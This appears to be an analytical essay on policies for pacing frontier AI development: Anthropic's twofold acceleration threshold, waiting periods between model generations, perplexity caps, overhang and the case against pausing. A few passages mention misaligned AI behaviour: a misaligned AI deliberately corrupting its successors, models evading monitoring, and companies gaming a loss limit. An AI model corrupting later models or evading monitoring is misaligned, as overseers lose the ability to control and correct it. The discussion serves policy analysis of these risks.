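Governments often respond slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei notes that four years earlier AI could hardly program, and that it now writes most of the leading AI companies' code. A legislature that needed four years to respond to that change would have had to start before there was much evidence of it.

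In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. The plan presupposes a feedback loop that could become explosive, and it relies on a trigger that may come late. In Forethought's simulations of a sudden AI takeover of research, software became infinite after 5 to 16 months. Rival companies would have to confirm the trigger and agree on a response well within that time.

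### Anthropic's threshold of twice the earlier pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models, also has a numerical threshold. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic sees capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

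This threshold presupposes superexponential growth, or at least a break in trend. Under a steady exponential the pace never doubles, and on an S-curve the growth rate only falls. On a hyperbola, the remaining time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so half of the original time has gone when the pace has doubled. More generally, if the pace has risen m-fold over a period T, then

remaining time = T/(m − 1)

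According to Cotra, METR's estimate that the pace doubled compares the year from October 2025 with the year before it, so the midpoints of the two periods are 12 months apart. If growth were hyperbolic, the singularity would come about 12 months after the second midpoint, in April 2027. At the ends of METR's wider range, it would come 40 months after that midpoint if the pace had increased 1.3 times, and 6 months after if it had increased 3 times. Two averages can't establish that growth is hyperbolic, and even if it were, the lead time of this threshold would be very uncertain.

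It is also hard to tell when the pace has doubled. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure was above two.

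METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, though METR agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Cotra thinks Anthropic has passed the twofold threshold, while Anthropic, in its filing for a share listing that week, said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

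Nobody can tell from measurements this uncertain whether the pace has risen by a factor of 1.97 or 2.03. If growth is hyperbolic, a threshold at 1.5 times the earlier pace would leave two thirds of the original time before the singularity, instead of the half left by a threshold at 2, and so allow more time for such disputes. It would also produce more false alarms. And if the pace doubled once and then stayed constant, the threshold would correctly detect faster progress, but no explosion would follow.

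### A waiting period between model generations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a rule that would apply whether or not there were signs of explosive growth. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The proposal assumes a feedback loop whose speed depends on its generation time. If AI contributed nothing to AI research, the wait would not slow progress. If AI did the research and every improvement had to wait, Ord's theorem would rule out a finite-time singularity, because only a limited number of rounds of improvement would fit into a year.

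In the earlier four-phase example, monthly rounds that each added 10% made A grow by about 200% a year. Adding a 60-day wait to each round would reduce this to 46%, and a 90-day wait to 33%. These figures assume no useful research happens during the wait, which is unrealistic because developers could continue with their older models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a much smaller effect. Even if the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, the median delay would be about two months for a superhuman AI researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. Lifland still supports the idea and wants a longer wait.

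Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the wait may get longer. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would gain only two or three days. A longer interruption can therefore gain less time if the feedback loop keeps running.

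Waiting also gives people time to study a model before it shapes its successors. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one, and that large jumps between models leave society no chance to learn from the effects of intermediate systems. These reasons for waiting hold even if growth is not explosive.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on computing power for AI research with a lag, under which companies could use only models that are at least a certain number of months old for that research. They judge the cap to be about as good or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. The cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would have more lasting benefits.

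### Limits measured by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki suggests limiting the level of capability instead. AI companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and equals e raised to the power of the training loss. At a loss of 2.2, perplexity is about 9, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between nine equally likely tokens.

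An external limit like this would make capability level off until people raised the limit, whatever curve capability would otherwise have followed. A series of limits would therefore produce a series of S-curves. The proposal assumes that perplexity works as a control parameter, meaning that models with the same perplexity have similar abilities and pose similar risks. It doesn't require a forecast of when capability will reach a dangerous level. Developers can also predict the loss before a training run, which makes detection very fast.

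In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

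Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but scored only 137. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to the limit. They could change a model's training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in the tasks used for this training contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

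In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that publicly downloadable reasoning models with a fixed perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If this applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve their pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure a limit would slow them that much, because they would probably work harder on everything else.

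*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a limit despite these problems. Its example of gaming is a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words containing a Z. Auditors would easily catch this trick, though perhaps not subtler ones. A more serious worry is that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

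They also worry about overhang, meaning progress that companies make but can't yet use. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every nine months during an 18-month limit, the first training run afterwards could use algorithms four times as efficient. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for rapid progress after a restriction on training compute. The restriction must end suddenly, or someone must evade it, and progress must largely be able to catch up with its old path. Raising the limit in small steps would prevent a sudden catch-up, and restricting algorithm research would reduce the unused progress companies could build up.

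### The case against pausing and against precaution

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) favours a slower pace but calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states could build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a long delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

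Leicht (2026) similarly objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a country could halt AI development and then have to resume in a worse position. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development, going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. This requires good measurements of both, and it would work poorly if capability grew hyperbolically, because the time left to adjust would keep shrinking.

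Supporters of a stop think slower progress would not be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because making superintelligent AI safe may take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough if the driver can't see the edge. The comparison depends on there being a threshold at an unknown level of capability. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 12 weeks.

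The two sides also disagree about how much slowing down would help rivals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, that advantage should increasingly turn into faster research. Parrack also considers how the argument could fail, for example if export controls stopped working or if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not.

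Critics of precaution can make a more general argument against planning for the worst case. In the decision table, minimising the largest regret leads to acting now because the only catastrophe comes from waiting. Suppose we add a case where slowing down lets a less careful rival take the lead, and the loss is 100 from acting now, 5 from preparing and 0 from waiting. The largest regret of acting now rises from 20 to 100, and the rule then leads to preparing. A planner who uses this rule has to include the disasters that caution could cause as well as those it could prevent.
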